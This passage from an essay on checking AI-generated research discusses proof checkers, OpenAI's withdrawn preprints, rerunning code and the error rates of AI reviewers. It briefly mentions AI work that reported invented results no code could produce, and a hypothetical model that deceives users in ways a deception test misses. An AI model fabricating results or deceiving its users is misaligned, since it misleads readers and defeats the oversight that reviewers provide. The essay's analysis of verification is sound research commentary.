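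OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) attributes the withdrawals to a single sign error, which invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. A proof checker would have rejected a step that depended on the wrong sign. Readers had had only a day to look for mistakes, so the very small share withdrawn is not an error rate.

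An earlier release shows why review by other models is a weaker safeguard. In February, an OpenAI model attempted the ten research-level problems of First Proof, a challenge set by mathematicians. OpenAI acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. According to dig.watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, the work had included exchanges between the model and ChatGPT to verify the proofs. After expert feedback, OpenAI considered at least five of the proofs likely to be correct, but one it had been confident about turned out to be wrong.

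A proof checker confirms that a statement follows from the axioms, but not that it is the statement the author meant to prove. For example, Lean would accept a proof that every even prime greater than 2 is a perfect square, because there are no such primes. A model that translates a famous conjecture into Lean could make a similar but less obvious mistake by adding a condition that nothing satisfies or defining a term too narrowly. Another model checking the translation may overlook the same mistake.

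Formal proof still greatly reduces the amount that people have to read. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes an earlier OpenAI release that listed its twelve main results, with the exact formal statement and axioms for each. A mathematician can check the translation by reading those twelve statements and any new definitions they use, instead of 249 pages. The release was labelled "agent-reviewed", so at that point people still had to do this check.

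Epoch AI uses a program to test each AI solution to the problems in its collection of open mathematics problems, and records whether the program accepts it. But according to Epoch's *About FrontierMath* (2026), a solution counts in the main results only after a mathematician has confirmed it.

Even a correct proof of the intended statement may be unimportant. Lean accepts a proof that 2 + 2 = 4 as readily as a proof of a major conjecture, so mathematicians must still decide which results deserve attention.

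### Rerun code and retrieved sources

In other fields, the closest equivalent is to rerun a paper's code. This could expose invented results like those in the simulated conference, where no code could have produced the reported numbers. But a rerun would repeat any flaws in the experiment's design. If someone reran GPT-6 Astra's pilot study with the same token limit, many of the runs would again return no answer, and the results would appear to confirm the misleading finding. Rerunning code can also be expensive, or impossible if the data are private.

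Checking calculations takes less work. With the long prompt, Claude Code wrote 21 substantial Python scripts to test the astrophysics papers and found 91.1% of the numerical errors. Without tools, the same model found 79.1% with the same prompt. With the short prompt, Claude Code wrote no such scripts and found only 42.2%.

In astrophysics, the AI reviewer that retrieved cited papers also found more of the citation errors. Claude Code could have downloaded the papers but never did, and it found 26.7% of the errors. Skepthical, which has to retrieve them, found 46.7%. Retrieval gave no clear advantage in machine learning, where the models seemed to know the literature better.

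Checking with different tools may also make reviewers' errors less correlated. For numerical errors in astrophysics, the correlation between Skepthical's and Claude Code's detections was only about 0.04. Skepthical missed 20% of these errors and Claude Code 8.9%, but together they missed only about 2%. With a correlation of 0.5, they would have missed about 7%. Both systems use Claude Opus 4.7, which suggests that different methods of checking can matter more than different model families. This conclusion is tentative because, with only 45 errors, the true correlation could be as high as 0.3.

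A model still chooses which claims to check, so its blind spots can remain even when the tools are perfectly reliable. Skepthical's reviews caught 21 of the citation errors in astrophysics, but its citation module caught only 11 of those. Most of the module's misses happened because it never selected the claim for checking.

### Research without a mechanical check

Many claims cannot be checked by verifying a proof or rerunning code. A historian's reading of a document or a sociologist's interpretation of interviews depends on judgement, and so does any claim that a result is new or important. Other researchers can repeat a clinical trial, but not in the month that a reviewer has. Zubeldia and colleagues excluded novelty, significance, missing controls and the adequacy of experiments from their test because these generally have no clear right answer.

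Some AI safety research is hard to check against outside evidence even when its code is public. Suppose a paper reports that a new training method stops a model from deceiving its users. A reviewer can rerun the experiment and confirm the model's score on a test for deception, but must use judgement to decide whether the test would catch a model that deceives people in some other way. If the AI reviewers all overestimate the test, rerunning the code will not reveal their mistake.

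Expert judgement should carry more weight for claims like these, because little else could contradict a mistaken AI verdict. Experts also make mistakes, and Xi and colleagues cite controlled studies in which expert reviewers missed major errors and still recommended acceptance. But human reviewers' errors are less correlated with one another than AI reviewers' errors are, so a second expert is more likely to notice what the first missed. When a computer can check a proof or recalculate a table, experts have more time for the claims that only they can assess.
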